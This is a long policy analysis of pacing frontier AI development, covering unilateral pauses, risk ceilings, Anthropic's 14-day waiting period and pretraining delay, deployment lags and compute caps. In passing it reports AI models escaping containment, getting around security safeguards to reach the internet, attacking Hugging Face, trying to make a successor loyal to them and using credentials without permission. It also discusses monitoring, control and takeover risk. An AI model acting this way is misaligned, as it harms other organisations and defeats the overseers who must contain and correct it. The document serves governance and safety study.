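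The other reply is that a company can pause alone without giving up for good. The AI safety researcher Irving (2026), in *Against strawmanning unilateral pauses*, proposes that a company stop its capabilities research on terms it defines itself, move the staff to alignment and product work, and resume if nobody else follows. At most, the company would lose a limited amount of time. Irving also doubts that conditional promises are easier to get than an outright pause, because they require a company to act on ambiguous evidence about its rivals, which companies seldom do. Anthropic's two delay promises rely on this kind of evidence. Still, a company that paused for three months could find it hard to tell whether rivals were about to follow, and the pressure to resume would grow every week.

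### A threshold that did slow research

The best evidence that a threshold can slow a company comes from OpenAI's rule on hacking. Under this rule, a model is Critical if it can find and exploit unknown flaws in many well-protected systems without human help, or can plan and carry out new kinds of attack on such systems from a general instruction. OpenAI's *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026) explains that the company restricted its Astra model on August 7 because it could not rule out that the model was Critical. The company also paused all internal work on Astra that did not yet meet the stricter security requirements.

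Eleven days later, many of those activities were still paused. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) reports that the company had put its largest planned reinforcement learning run on hold while it tested the safeguards on smaller runs. The company's expanded automated monitoring uses roughly 20% as much computing power as the work it checks. OpenAI concluded in *Path to Astra* on September 1 that the model was indeed Critical, the first it had placed in that category. A version of the model was available to the public by November.

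The threshold only partly explains the slowdown. OpenAI attributes it both to the Astra finding and to the break-in at Hugging Face in July, so it might have acted without a framework. Research on other models also took up most of the computing power freed during the first week. But because of the threshold, a test result meant that OpenAI had to secure the work before continuing, and the delay gave it time to do so.

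The same framework had seemed less decisive two weeks earlier. OpenAI had rated its newest model, GPT-5.6, as High for hacking, and experts told Fortune (2026) that the July break-in might mean the company had already crossed its own Critical line. Peter Wildeford of the AI Policy Network said OpenAI needed to explain how the threshold worked if a model could find an unknown flaw, escape and attack another company without crossing it. Another view in the article was that the threshold might require a more serious flaw, such as one giving control of a computer's operating system. It was up to OpenAI to choose between these readings, both of which are reasonable.

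### Why holding back a release does not slow the loop

Keeping a dangerous model from the public protects people from its misuse, but the company can still use it to build the next one. In *Anthropic and OpenAI employees fear unreleased AI models are too unsafe*, Mills (2026) reported for Axios on November 24 that both companies had unreleased models far more powerful than their public ones. More than two dozen sources described internal debates about these models. Many employees no longer believed the models could be released safely, and tests had shown the models were difficult or impossible to contain or control. Some sources thought the problem could be solved, while others wanted the companies to stop training new models.

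One option under debate is to keep future frontier models for internal use only. This would be the strictest possible release gate, but research could still speed up. The company's scientists would still have their best model to help with research, and computing power that would have served it to customers could go to experiments instead. Outsiders would also have less chance to notice dangerous behaviour. An unreleased version of Claude has already helped prove the Riemann hypothesis, and unreleased OpenAI models carried out the attack on Hugging Face.

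The article relies on anonymous sources, and "many employees" could be a small share of two large workforces. Its central claim about safety is also hard to check without access to the models. But even if the staff were wrong about how dangerous the models are, a release gate would not stop a company from using an unreleased model for research.

Both companies partly accepted the point in their responses. An Anthropic spokesperson told Mills that "keeping a model internal doesn't make it safe" and that the company's responsibility starts in training. OpenAI pointed to new safety requirements that could slow its releases. *Managing frontier AI risk*, which OpenAI published the same month, also describes safeguards for earlier stages. OpenAI isolates models during research, tests their alignment, and monitors them when staff use them internally. These measures could make internal research safer,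 but they slow it only if the company holds back work that fails them.

### A legal ceiling on risk

In August 2026, the AI Futures Project described a stronger version of a company promise, in which outsiders would judge the risk and the government would enforce the limit. Several independent assessors would get roughly the same access as an employee at each frontier company. The company would present its safety case, and each assessor would estimate the chance of a catastrophe from the company's planned work over a period such as the next month. The government would take a weighted average of the estimates, using the same weights for every company, and require it to stay below a legal ceiling. A company above the ceiling would have to stop using a model, improve its safeguards or change its plans until the estimate fell below it.

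The assessors would judge the company's internal research as well as its releases. They would also have to consider what might go wrong next, such as a training run that produced a much more capable model than expected, or a model caught trying to gain unmonitored access to a data centre. The company would need a plan for each, and the assessors would need to believe that managers would follow it under pressure.

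As an example of a ceiling, the project suggested about a 1% risk of irreversible AI takeover per company per month. It started from these assumptions:

- At full speed, AI would take 18 months to get from automating all coding to outperforming top human experts at almost everything.
- The chance of a takeover during a full-speed transition would be 75%.
- Good regulation could reduce this to about 40% while the US stayed ahead of China.
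- Three companies would be at the frontier.

Three companies over 18 months make 54 company-months. If *r* is the risk in each, and the risks are independent, the chance of getting through all of them is (1 − *r*)^54. For a total risk of 40%, that chance must be 60%, so:

*r* = 1 − 0.6^(1/54) ≈ 0.9%

The same calculation gives a risk of about 2.5% per company per month without regulation, so a ceiling near 1% would remove more than half of it.

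The numbers are illustrative, and the project is highly uncertain about them. The result also depends on the length of the transition, which the calculation assumes will run at full speed even though regulation is supposed to slow it. If the transition took three years, a 40% total risk would allow only about 0.5% per month, and a 1% ceiling would let the total reach 66%. The project expects the risk to be lower early and higher later, so an actual ceiling would have to vary.

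Even a 1% monthly risk is far above what other industries accept. The project compares it with US aviation rules, which allow at most a one-in-a-billion chance of catastrophic failure per flight hour. A 1% monthly risk is about 1 in 73,000 per hour, roughly 14,000 times the aviation limit, and the possible loss is far greater than one aircraft.

A ceiling on risk has some advantages over a simple slowdown. Under a ceiling, a company would benefit from using an algorithm that was ten times less efficient but easier to oversee, because this would lower the company's estimated risk. If a company caught a model trying to make its successor loyal to it, assessors could require the company to withdraw that model, which would help more than slowing all research a little. A company with a convincing safety case could also move ahead and use its better AI for safety research.

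The promise is hard to apply because it depends on an estimate of risk. Suppose three assessors with equal weight put a company's monthly risk at 0.2%, 0.8% and 2.5%. The average is about 1.2%, which is above the 1% threshold, so the company must change its plans. If someone persuades the most worried assessor to say 1.9% instead, the average falls just below 1% and work continues. Nobody can check who was right by simply waiting. By the 3 ÷ *n* rule from Utah's prescribing pilot, ruling out a monthly risk above 1% would take 300 company-months without a takeover, or more than eight years with three companies, and a single takeover in that time would end the test.

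### Safeguards first or limits first

In its August proposal, the AI Futures Project called a risk ceiling its best guess at the ideal system, but thought it would need more preparation than simpler rules. By late November, the project and people at Anthropic openly disagreed over this approach. Amodei and Evan Hubinger, who leads the company's alignment work, favour holding back models whose safeguards lag behind their abilities. Hubinger wrote in September that "the speed of development is quickly becoming too fast for us to keep safe". Lifland (2026), in *Reacting to Dario’s “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2”*, disagrees on behalf of the project and points to its post "Safety-case-based pacing is not the right way to pace right now". The project wants to limit the inputs to capabilities research first, above all by capping computing power, as Larsen and Dean (2026) propose in *Pacing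 AI via Compute Reallocation*.

The project's August post describes possible problems with risk assessments. They need competent assessors, and existing outside reviews such as METR's do not quantify the risk. Companies would press the assessors to be lenient. A hostile government could use a subjective judgement to punish a company it disliked, whereas a limit on computing power applies to everyone and is easier to check. A monthly ceiling might also lead companies to manage near-term risks and neglect alignment research that takes years.

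There are good replies to some of these objections to Amodei's approach. A limit on computing power treats careful and careless companies alike, and it can leave a dangerous model in use. Limiting inputs also only postpones hard judgements, since someone still has to decide when to raise the limit. The two approaches can work together. Lifland agrees that the government should be able to block a release, a training run or internal use of a model when the risk is too high, although he expects these decisions to be contentious.

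This reflects a disagreement about how close anyone is to knowing how to build very capable AI safely. Amodei thinks good choices can make the risks very small. Lifland thinks a year or two of safety research will probably not be enough, even with AI's help. If Amodei is right, companies can meet a rule that bars them from proceeding until their safeguards are ready. If Lifland is right, no honest safety case for the most capable models would pass for many years, and the rule would either impose a long pause or become a formality.

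Researchers could test some of this. Several teams could assess the same company from the same evidence without consulting each other. If their estimates differed tenfold, whether the company met a 1% ceiling would depend mostly on who assessed it. Researchers could also train a model to hide a dangerous tendency, write an ordinary-looking safety case for it and see how many assessors found the problem. Assessors could also forecast events that happen often enough to score, such as agents leaving a test environment or using credentials without permission. Bad forecasts would be a strong reason not to rely on the assessors, though good ones would not prove that they could predict a takeover. A trial of limits on computing power should measure whether research slows as predicted or companies compensate by using computing power more efficiently.

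Incidents that continue after a company has fixed its known weaknesses would be especially informative. OpenAI isolated its research systems better within weeks of the July break-in, which supports the view that holding models back can give safeguards time to catch up. But containing a model is easier than ensuring that it won't try to escape, and the people who spoke to Mills said that researchers had not found a technical way to control the most advanced models. Until they do, requiring a convincing safety case would probably slow frontier development more than its supporters at the companies expect, provided that someone other than the company decides what counts as convincing.

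## Anthropic's waiting period and training delay

On November 30, 2026, Anthropic applied both approaches to itself. It adopted a short waiting period, which limits capabilities research regardless of the state of its safeguards, and it delayed its next large training run to allow time to improve them. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Amodei (2026) presented these measures as first steps towards rules he wants the law to impose on every frontier company.

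### What Anthropic announced

*Dario's 'Pacing 2.0', a Speed Limit on AI Building AI* (Parekh, 2026) reports that Anthropic will wait 14 days after training a model that advances the frontier before using it for capabilities research. Staff may still use the model for safety and security work during that time. Parekh adds that Amodei calls these steps experiments rather than permanent commitments.

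Anthropic also delayed pretraining of its next model by at least six weeks, from November to January, according to the announcement reproduced by StanislavKrym (2026) in *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks*. Pretraining is the first and largest stage of training, in which a model learns from a vast body of text. Anthropic had decided that the next generation needed better alignment and security than it could offer at the time, including better protection against theft of the model's weights, the numbers that make up a trained model. Amodei says that no incident prompted the delay. The company will extend it if it isn't satisfied with its progress by January, according to The Straits Times' *Anthropic CEO Amodei outlines plan to put ‘speed limit’ on AI* (2026).

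The third step was to move more staff from the main capabilities teams to alignment, security and safeguards. Dozens of technical employees had already moved, and more than 100 others were now following, including several of the most senior capabilities leads. The Straits Times reports that Anthropic had used the delay to find and fix over 18,000 security issues in its internal systems. Parekh notes that the company's own models found many of them. The total doesn't show how many of the issues were serious.

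Moving staff may do more for oversight than either delay, because it adds 100 skilled people to the company's oversight work and takes some labour away from capabilities research.

### Amodei's case for a wait

Amodei thinks a pause in AI development is both infeasible and undesirable, because authoritarian states must not build powerful AI first, the benefits are large, and he believes people can build AI safely. He says Anthropic would stop if it came to believe they could not. But AI is now overtaking people in one field after another, and he thinks companies need to slow down enough to make careful choices.

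He is particularly worried about full recursive self-improvement, which he thinks may be possible soon and would be dangerous for any company to attempt. A law against it would have to specify which uses of AI are unacceptable, because AI has helped improve AI in harmless ways for years, for example by writing code that filters data. A waiting period avoids the need for that distinction. It lets AI take part in research but delays the start of each new model.

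Amodei proposes five principles for legislation, one of which would make every company wait perhaps 60 to 90 days before using a significantly more capable frontier model to improve future ones. A government agency could lengthen the wait substantially. He calls it "a control rod that limits the speed of the AI automation loop", after the rods that slow the chain reaction in a nuclear reactor.

Anthropic's wait is less than a quarter of the minimum he recommends. The Straits Times treats the gap as a sign of commercial pressure, including from investors. Anthropic had gone public earlier in November, and its shares had fallen below their initial price the week before the announcement. They rose about 8% on the morning of the announcement, so investors do not appear to have reacted badly, though other factors could have moved the price.

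Competition would also explain the gap. Amodei writes that the leading US companies are rarely more than a few months apart. If Anthropic alone waited 60 days with every model, it could lose its lead, whereas a law would hold back its American rivals too. He also says the 14 days may grow over time.

### Why a wait buys less time than it lasts

During a two-month wait, people and agents continue their research with the previous model and lose only the extra speed the new one would have given them.

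An example with invented numbers shows the effect. Suppose that building a new model takes 12 months at today's research speed, and that each new model doubles that speed. A company has just finished model A. If it can use A immediately, it builds model B in six months, C in three and D in one and a half.

During a two-month wait, the company works at its old speed and completes two of the 12 months of work needed for B. It then does the other ten at double speed, which takes five months. B therefore arrives after seven months instead of six.

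| Model being built | Months without a wait | Months with a two-month wait | Added time |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| B | 6 | 2 + 5 = 7 | 1 |
| C | 3 | 2 + 2 = 4 | 1 |
| D | 1.5 | 2 + 0.5 = 2.5 | 1 |
| E | 0.75 | 1.5 | 0.75 |

Each two-month wait costs one month as long as building the next model takes longer than the wait. In general:

time lost per generation = length of wait × (1 − 1 ÷ speedup from the new model)

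A 60-day wait sets research back 12 days if the new model makes research 1.25 times as fast as its predecessor did, and 54 days if it makes research ten times as fast. The loss stays below 60 days unless the old model is useless by comparison.

In the last row of the table, unlike the others, the company with the wait in force builds E in a month and a half, before D is allowed to do any research. From then on, the company always has at least one finished model that it is not yet allowed to use.

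The example also supports Amodei's comparison with a control rod, because the wait has the largest proportional effect when research is fastest. It lengthens B's development time by a sixth, C's by a third and D's by two-thirds, and it doubles E's. Without a wait, the development times of 6, 3, 1.5 and so on never add up to more than 12 months, so the company would produce an unlimited number of models within a year. This is impossible in practice, because real research also needs hardware and time for experiments. But the wait prevents it even in the toy example, since all the research in any two-month period has to rely on models that existed when the period began.

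But the wait becomes less useful to the people examining the models. If the example continues under the same rules, the company finishes model E in month 15, the next model in month 16, and another three weeks later. Each model still waits two months, but the examiners have to study three models in that time.

### What the takeoff model predicts

In practice, research speed does not double at regular intervals. For a more detailed estimate, the AI Futures Project uses a takeoff model, which simulates how AI progress might accelerate as AI takes over more of the research. Two relevant milestones in the model are a Superhuman AI Researcher, which matches the best people at AI research and can automate it fully, and a Top-Expert-Dominating AI, which can automate nearly all white-collar work.

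The takeoff model depends heavily on "research taste", the judgement of which experiments are worth running. *AI Takeoff*, a post by ronbodkin (2026) on the online forum LessWrong, describes the model as assuming that AI's research taste improves by three standard deviations for every year's worth of progress at the 2025 pace. On a bell curve, about one person in 740 is at least three standard deviations above average. In the model, if progress runs at twice the 2025 pace, taste improves twice as fast in calendar time, which raises the pace again.

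Computing power, by contrast, grows by about 180% a year regardless of how quickly research advances. After a 60-day wait, a company would have roughly 18% more computing power, which it could use to run more experiments or more copies of the old model.

Lifland used the takeoff model to estimate what Amodei's proposals would achieve. A wait of 60 to 90 days would delay the full automation of AI research by a median of about two months, and the automation of nearly all white-collar work by 3.5 to 5 months. A 14-day wait would delay them by about two weeks and four weeks, respectively. The delay to white-collar automation is longer because more generations of models come before it, and each has to wait.

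Two assumptions increase the wait's estimated effect. The wait starts in January 2027, much sooner than Congress is likely to pass a law, and it applies to every incremental improvement in a model. Lifland also stresses that the medians come from wide distributions.

Gould and Bostock (2026), in *A 60-day waiting period would delay ASI by only 126 days*, used the most recent version of the same takeoff model to estimate how much a waiting period would delay a later milestone, superintelligence. They found that a 60-day wait would delay it by 126 days and a 14-day wait by 37. They explain that the delays are short because, as in the toy example, research continues with the best model already in use, which is only slightly behind.

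| | Full automation of AI research | Nearly all white-collar work | Superintelligence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Source | Lifland | Lifland | Gould and Bostock |
| 14-day wait | About 2 weeks | About 4 weeks | 37 days |
| 60-day wait | About 2 months | About 3.5 months or more | 126 days |
| 90-day wait | About 2 months | Up to about 5 months | Not estimated |

The two sets of results are consistent. Superintelligence is the last milestone, so the most waiting periods accumulate before it and its delays are the longest. Differences in how each team set up the takeoff model may also explain some of the gap. Both teams used the AI Futures Project's work, so their agreement does not independently confirm that the delays would be this long.

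A 60-day wait would delay superintelligence by 126 days, about twice the length of the wait itself, although the headline "only 126 days" seems to imply that a wait works badly. Gould and Bostock are disappointed because the delay falls short of Amodei's own goal. In his September essay, he argued that an extra year or two could greatly reduce the risk that something goes seriously wrong, and 126 days is only about a third of a year.

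Longer waits also seem to produce less delay per day of waiting. In Gould and Bostock's results, each day of a 14-day wait delays superintelligence by 2.6 days, and each day of a 60-day wait by 2.1. Some decline is inevitable, because a company that could never use its new models for research would still eventually reach the same point with the old one. At 2.1 days per day of waiting, a one-year delay would require a wait of nearly six months, and the wait needed is probably longer. Larsen and Dean estimate that limiting capabilities research to 15% of computing power would gain about a year.

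All of these figures could be wrong by far more than the effect of a wait. ronbodkin thinks AI will be slow to learn which measured improvements have real value, because that kind of judgement is hard to measure and needs testing in the real world. In his version of the takeoff model, this part of research taste improves by 0.5 standard deviations per year of progress instead of 3. That one change moves the arrival of AI that can do nearly all white-collar work from June 2027 to February 2029. The 20-month shift is almost five times Gould and Bostock's estimate for a 60-day wait.

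If he is right, the world has more time, but each wait probably adds less of it, because the company loses little by continuing to use the old model when the new one would speed up research only slightly.

### Six weeks that may buy three days

The takeoff model gives a much smaller effect for the pretraining delay. Lifland estimates that the delay pushes back dangerous capabilities by a median of two or three days, though he thinks this estimate is slightly too low.

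Anthropic delayed one step and left the rest of its research running. Staff can keep testing ideas during the six weeks, so a run that starts in January can use better methods than a November run would have. The hardware meant for pretraining can do other work in the meantime, such as experiments or further training of existing models. OpenAI similarly shifted computing power to other work when it restricted Astra in August.

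Amodei calls the same six weeks "very substantial", and he could also be right, because he is comparing them with one company's lead over another, which may be only a few months. Delaying its next product can seriously hurt a company's business even if the delay gives the world almost no extra time before dangerous AI arrives.

Some readers doubted that Anthropic had given anything up. In the comments on StanislavKrym's post, one asks whether Anthropic had just finished pretraining one set of models and would now use its computing power for their later training, as it would have done anyway. Another replies that an employee would probably expose a false claim this public. Records of what the hardware did before and during the delay would be better evidence than either argument.

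OpenAI had also delayed training its most powerful models in September, after an internal model got around security safeguards and gained unauthorised access to the internet. *Anthropic CEO delays model training, urges AI guardrails* (Lotz, 2026) reports the delay but not its length, so it can't show which company gave up more. The companies differ more clearly in their reasons, since OpenAI stopped because something had gone wrong, as it had in July, while Anthropic says it acted before anything did. A company that waits for an incident is relying on noticing it and on the damage being limited.

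### The nine-month version

In August, the AI Futures Project suggested a much longer wait of nine months. In the toy example, this would increase the time needed to build B, C and D from 10.5 months to 21, while a two-month wait would increase it to 13.5.

elifland and romeo (2026), in *Comparing AI R&D compute caps and deployment lags*, describe several ways to write such a rule. The simplest is a lag based on age, which requires models to be a certain number of months old. A lag based on ability would instead allow any model no more capable than those the company had trained by that date. The second kind has a practical advantage. If a company discovered that its nine-month-old model was prone to sabotage, it could train a safer one of similar ability and start using it immediately.

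A freeze is stricter than a lag. Someone picks a level of ability, and no model above it may do capabilities research. The best permitted model then stays the same until someone raises the level, whereas under a lag it keeps improving, several months behind the frontier. A freeze would therefore need the kind of decision that companies and governments find hard to agree on.

In the post's comparison, lags and freezes are about as good as a limit on computing power, or slightly worse. A limit on computing power would slow research immediately, while a lag has more effect in the long run and changes which AI does the research. The post favours combining them if that is politically feasible.

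A nine-month lag would be far harder for one company to adopt alone. Rivals a few months behind would soon be doing research with better models than the leader could use. Even if a law imposed the lag on every US company, it would still matter how far behind China's companies are, which is much less of a concern with a two-week wait.

### What counts as a new model

Anthropic's wait applies to each model that "advances the frontier of capabilities", and Amodei's proposed law would apply to models with significantly greater capabilities. Neither sets a measurable threshold. Companies save many versions of a model, called checkpoints, during training, and may improve the model again after they start using it. A company could therefore avoid a wait by making a series of improvements, each too small to count as significant.

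Suppose a law defined "significant" as 20% better on some agreed scale, and a company made ten new versions, each 5% better than the one before. If the regulator compared each version with the one just before it, none would have to wait, although the tenth would be 63% better than the original. If the regulator compared each version with the most recent one that had completed a wait, the fourth would trigger a new wait.

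annawang (2026), in *Delaying Internal Deployments Until After X Days of Safety Testing*, proposes the second comparison. Once any checkpoint in a family of models is substantially more capable than the last model to complete its wait, the whole family is covered. A company that wrongly claimed an exemption would face a penalty, and a minimum level of ability would keep the rule away from small, harmless models. This makes evasion by small steps much harder, but people would still have to agree on how to measure capability when a model improves at coding and gets no better at anything else.

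The rule must also specify when the waiting period starts. If it starts when a company saves an early checkpoint, most of the wait may pass before anyone has a finished model to examine. In annawang's version, the company sends an auditor a hash of each checkpoint, a short fingerprint computed from its exact weights. For a set number of days after that, the company may use the checkpoint internally only for safety testing. Any change to the weights would change the hash, so the company could not file an unfinished model and then use a later one in its place. It could keep training a waiting checkpoint, but each version it wanted to use would have to complete its own wait.

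The post rejects a stricter rule that would also stop the company from training the next checkpoint. Such a rule would give developers a reason to save fewer checkpoints for testing. Better methods would also accumulate while training was paused, which could make the next model a sudden improvement.

A hash proves that a model existed by a certain date, but it cannot show that nobody used the model in secret. Lifland (2026) argues in *Verified Compute Allocation Disclosures as a Foundational Governance Tool* that checking a delay in internal use therefore requires an account of how the company uses its computing power. If auditors cannot see what some of the hardware is doing, the company can run the model there during the delay.

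### Exemptions

Anthropic's exemption for safety work keeps that work going and also gives safety researchers, for 14 days, a better model than their colleagues in capabilities research have. This advantage is short, but it recurs with every new model, and a longer wait would increase it.

The large overlap between safety and capabilities research is a problem. An engineer who uses the new model to find a fault in a reward signal may make the next model both safer and more capable. The problem is more acute in testing, because a company has to give a model research to do to learn whether it can automate AI research, and the results may be useful. A careful rule could require staff to keep those results away from other projects until the wait ends. Anthropic could help by publishing how many projects used the new model during each 14-day wait, and for what purpose.

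Emergencies are a better case for an exemption. annawang would allow an auditor to release one named checkpoint early for one named incident, for example if a model is already causing damage and a newly trained one could counter it. A standards body would then have to confirm or revoke the decision. Naming both makes it harder for a company to use the exemption as general permission.

### Letting the public have the model first

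A waiting period that covers only a company's own research need not delay the model's release. Customers and outside researchers could use a new model before the company could use it for capabilities research, which would reverse the usual order. Outsiders might find faults the company had missed, and the public would know more about the model before it helped build its successor.

The order creates a loophole, however, because a rival could use the newly released model for its own capabilities research on the first day. elifland and romeo therefore distinguish waits that apply only to internal models from uniform waits, which also cover models released by other companies. Anthropic's 14-day wait binds only Anthropic. Amodei's proposed law appears to cover every use of a new frontier model to improve future ones, so it would close the loophole if regulators could enforce it against a company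 that used a rival's model through an ordinary customer account.

Releasing a model early is also a bad idea if the model can help people carry out serious attacks. Anthropic has paused the general release of new frontier models until its filters against misuse improve, so for now its waiting period won't give the public earlier access.

### Whether 14 days is worth having

In *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier*, Häggström (2026) argues that the offer is almost worthless. He supposes that six more generations of Claude would lead to AI that Anthropic could no longer control. Six waits of 14 days would then add 84 days before a probable catastrophe. He calls even this optimistic, since it assumes that no progress takes place during the waits and that Anthropic keeps control for six generations.

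The toy example supports his point about progress. If each model doubles the speed of research, six waits would delay research by 42 days instead of 84. This is close to Gould and Bostock's 37 days, but partly by coincidence, because they did not assume six generations or a doubling each time.

Häggström's deeper objection is moral. Amodei thinks a longer wait is desirable but will not adopt one without rules that bind his competitors. Häggström replies that anyone on course to destroy the world should take every chance to delay doing so, whatever others do. He supports a position called "Stop Unilaterally and Raise Awareness" (SURA).

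RogerDearnaley, a commenter on StanislavKrym's post, gives the opposing argument with illustrative odds. If things have an 80% chance of going well when Anthropic builds the most powerful AI quickly, and a 60% chance when another company does, then stopping alone is a bad bet for Anthropic. The conclusion depends on those two numbers, and a company has an interest in believing that it is the safer builder. The argument is also about stopping, so it does not show why 14 days is the right length for a company that wants to stay in the race, when 30 days might also leave it in front.

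Lifland is less dismissive than Häggström, although he too wants a much longer slowdown. He calls the effect of 14 days "non-negligible" if Anthropic keeps the wait throughout the takeoff, and he sees value in practising the technique. Practice seems the best argument for the trial. Before a company can obey a 90-day rule, its staff must decide which models the rule covers, block access to them, sort research into permitted and forbidden kinds, and handle requests for exceptions. It is better to discover problems with these steps in a two-week trial than in a legal regime that everyone depends on.

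Anthropic could report when each wait began and ended, how often staff asked for exceptions and how much the wait slowed them down, so that companies that adopt the same rule later don't have to repeat Anthropic's mistakes. Measuring the slowdown would be particularly valuable because the current estimates all come from simulations.

### What people would examine during the wait

Anthropic has promised not to use a new model for certain research for 14 days. The promise does not require anyone to learn anything about the model in that time, and no finding would automatically extend the wait. annawang's proposal is stricter, because it makes the wait a minimum period of safety testing. It also raises the possibility of ending the wait only when the model meets some condition. A condition ties the delay to what people find out, but it is much harder to enforce than a date, because someone has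 to judge whether the model has met it, and that brings back the disputes over safety cases.

A company can do a lot of short tests in two weeks, because it can run thousands of copies of a model at once and measure how often they take forbidden actions. But running more copies won't reveal problems that take longer to develop, such as an agent that starts to behave badly only after a month on the same project. Because more capable models may have faults that appear only in large groups of agents, in long tasks or in what the agents remember from earlier work, annawang would start the wait at 10 days and perhaps raise it to 90. A 90-day wait would leave time for a month-long test, a correction and a second test.

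The staff who test the model need to know in advance what they are looking for. Before the wait starts, the company could write down which tests it will run, who will read the results and which findings would keep the model out of research for longer. An outside evaluator could then compare the plan with what happened.

The wait would also be a good time for staff to take the comprehension audits that Bodkin and colleagues propose. Two weeks is long enough for dozens of audits on how the new model was developed. If staff could not explain an important part of its training, Anthropic would learn this before the model began work on a successor that they would understand even less.

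## A cap on computing power for capabilities research

A compute cap lets a company use its newest model at once but allows only a fixed share of its computing power to go to capabilities research. A waiting period restricts which models may do that research, but doesn't limit how much hardware the older ones use. Because the cap covers the total, it would prevent what happened at OpenAI in August, when hardware freed by restricting one model went to research on others.

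On November 17, 2026, Larsen and Dean published a plan to cap the computing power used for capabilities research. Companies would first publish verified compute allocation disclosures, which are regular, independently audited reports of how they use their computing power. They would then lower the share that goes to capabilities research. Larsen and Dean published quickly because they consider the matter urgent, and they are not very confident in any single detail.

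### From logs to a published report

The company would start by keeping a database of every job that runs on its hardware, with each job measured in GPU-hours (one AI chip running for one hour). Each entry would record who ran the job, when, and on what kind of chip. For research jobs, it would link to the code and data, the agent that started the job, and any further jobs or agents the job started. When someone uses a finished model, the entry would include the amount of text processed and whether the company later trained on that text. It would also include a transcript, unless the company has agreed not to keep that customer's data.

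The links matter because agents now launch many of the experiments. If a researcher asks an agent to improve a data filter and the agent starts 40 small training runs, a log without links would show 41 seemingly unrelated jobs, and an auditor would struggle to tell what most of them were for.

Chips differ in speed, so the company would then convert the hours to a common unit, such as hours on Nvidia's H100 chip, and add them up. It would also publish the conversion rates, because they affect the shares whenever research and customer service run on different chips.

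AI classifiers and human reviewers would sort the jobs into capabilities work and everything else. Larsen and Dean define capabilities work as anything that makes models more capable, even if it also makes them safer. This includes experiments on algorithms and data, training runs, and the agents that help with either. Idle hardware, such as spares and new racks that aren't yet running, would have its own category.

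The company would publish the shares perhaps every two weeks, along with its methods, an estimated error rate and any discrepancies the auditor could not resolve. It would also describe about 30 projects from outside the capabilities category, picked at random in proportion to the computing power they used. A sample like this is good at exposing large errors, provided someone can recognise a misclassified project from its description. If 10% of the computing power in the other research categories actually went to capabilities research, at least one such project would appear in about 96% of reports (1 − 0.9^30). If the figure were 1%, one would appear in only about 26% of reports, but almost certainly in at least one report within a year.

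Larsen and Dean want companies to publish through a channel that carries penalties for false reports. They would start with the safety frameworks that California's SB 53 requires, and later move to financial filings or a dedicated regulation. They expect chief executives to check the figures carefully if they might be liable for them. That wouldn't stop an executive who wanted to lie, or staff who misled the executive.

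### Two-thirds for research, or one-fifth

Larsen and Dean illustrate the disclosure with two invented examples:

| Use of computing power | Without pacing | With pacing |
|---|---:|---:|
| Serving customers | 19% | 51% |
| Customer use that the company trains on | 2% | 1% |
| Capabilities research | 64% | 19% |
| Other research | 4% | 11% |
| Filters against misuse | 4% | 11% |
| Idle | 7% | 7% |

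Customer use that feeds into training counts as capabilities work, so the capabilities total falls from 66% to 20%.

The unpaced example is fairly realistic. *Safety Research and the Allocation of Frontier Compute* (Gan, 2026) cites Anthropic's stock market filing, which implies that at most 27% of the company's spending on computing power in the first half of 2026 went to serving paying customers. Estimates for OpenAI put research and development at about three-quarters of such spending in 2024 and half in 2025. These figures are in dollars rather than hours, and they include some safety research.

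In the example, about 70% of the computing power moved out of capabilities research goes to customers, so the company could sell more of its existing products. Anthropic says that demand has historically exceeded its capacity. However, Gan cites estimates that when the price of AI output falls by 1%, customers buy only slightly over 1% more in the short run. If they buy 1.1% more, a company would have to cut its price by about 60% to sell 2.7 times as much, and its revenue would rise by only 9%. Customers may respond more strongly over time. But the company would also be delaying a better model that it hopes will earn more, so it would still have a commercial reason to oppose the cap.

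### Why a large cut gains about a year

Larsen and Dean roughly estimate that a 15% cap starting in January 2027 would delay the rapid takeoff by a year. The start date is only weeks after they published the plan, so in practice companies would have to adopt the cap voluntarily, and the estimate depends on them obeying it. Larsen and Dean think a year is probably too little to prevent an AI takeover, and would use the time to set up a more durable arrangement.

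A year may seem little for a cut of more than three-quarters. Gan's model, although he built it for another purpose, helps to explain the size of the delay. He assumes that the pace of research rises with the square root of the computing power used for it, so four times the hardware only doubles the pace. He also assumes that a company's computing power doubles every six months, and that the takeoff, which begins once AI has automated all coding, lasts 18 months at full speed, as in the AI Futures Project's example of a risk ceiling. Under these assumptions:

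length of takeoff in months = 12 × log₂(1 + 1.83 ÷ *m*)

Here *m* is the square root of the new research share divided by the old one. The 1.83 represents the research that a company at full speed completes in 18 months. Gan calculates that halving the research share delays the end of the takeoff by 4.1 months. The other rows apply his formula to a company that starts with a 66% share:

| Share for capabilities research | Pace when the cap starts | Length of takeoff | Delay |
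|---|---:|---:|---:|
| 66% (no cap) | 100% | 18 months | None |
| 33% | 71% | 22.1 months | 4.1 months |
| 20% | 55% | 25.3 months | 7.3 months |
| 15% | 48% | 27.3 months | 9.3 months |
| 5% | 28% | 35.2 months | 17.2 months |

The nine months for a 15% cap is close to Larsen and Dean's year. Their cap would probably start before AI had automated all coding, so it would have more time to work.

The delay is limited partly because the cap is a percentage of a growing total. If computing power doubles every six months, a company that cuts its research share from 66% to 15% will, after about 13 months, be using as much hardware for capabilities research as it did before the cut. A limit on the absolute amount would prevent this. An online essay, *How should you slow down AI progress if it becomes necessary?*, proposes a hard cap on the total computing power that companies can use for internal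 research. It recommends caps that rise at an adjustable rate over a complete pause, because nobody can know in advance exactly when extra time will be most useful.

The estimate also depends on the square root. If research slowed in direct proportion to its computing power, a 15% cap would initially leave 23% of the pace instead of 48%. *Forecasting AI Time Horizon Under Compute Slowdowns* (2025) uses a simple model in which computing power has a stronger effect. In that model, halving the growth rate of computing power also halves the growth rate of the length of tasks that AI can complete. But the model rules out a takeoff driven by better software alone, which is one of the main dangers a cap is supposed to slow.

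### The August minimums and why publication matters

The AI Futures Project had proposed a stricter version in August. Companies would use at least 70% of their computing power for external inference (running finished models to serve customers) and at least 25% for published safety research, leaving at most 5% for capabilities research. The project assumed that the safety research would advance capabilities as much as another 5% would, so it modelled the proposal as giving capabilities research a 10% share. Raising the minimum for external inference to 100% would amount to a pause, since hardware not serving customers would have to stay idle.

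An auditor could find it very hard to tell whether a company was really using the 25% minimum for safety, because most research mixes safety and capabilities work and the company knows much more about its own research than a regulator does. The project suggests instead checking whether the company has published the code and results.

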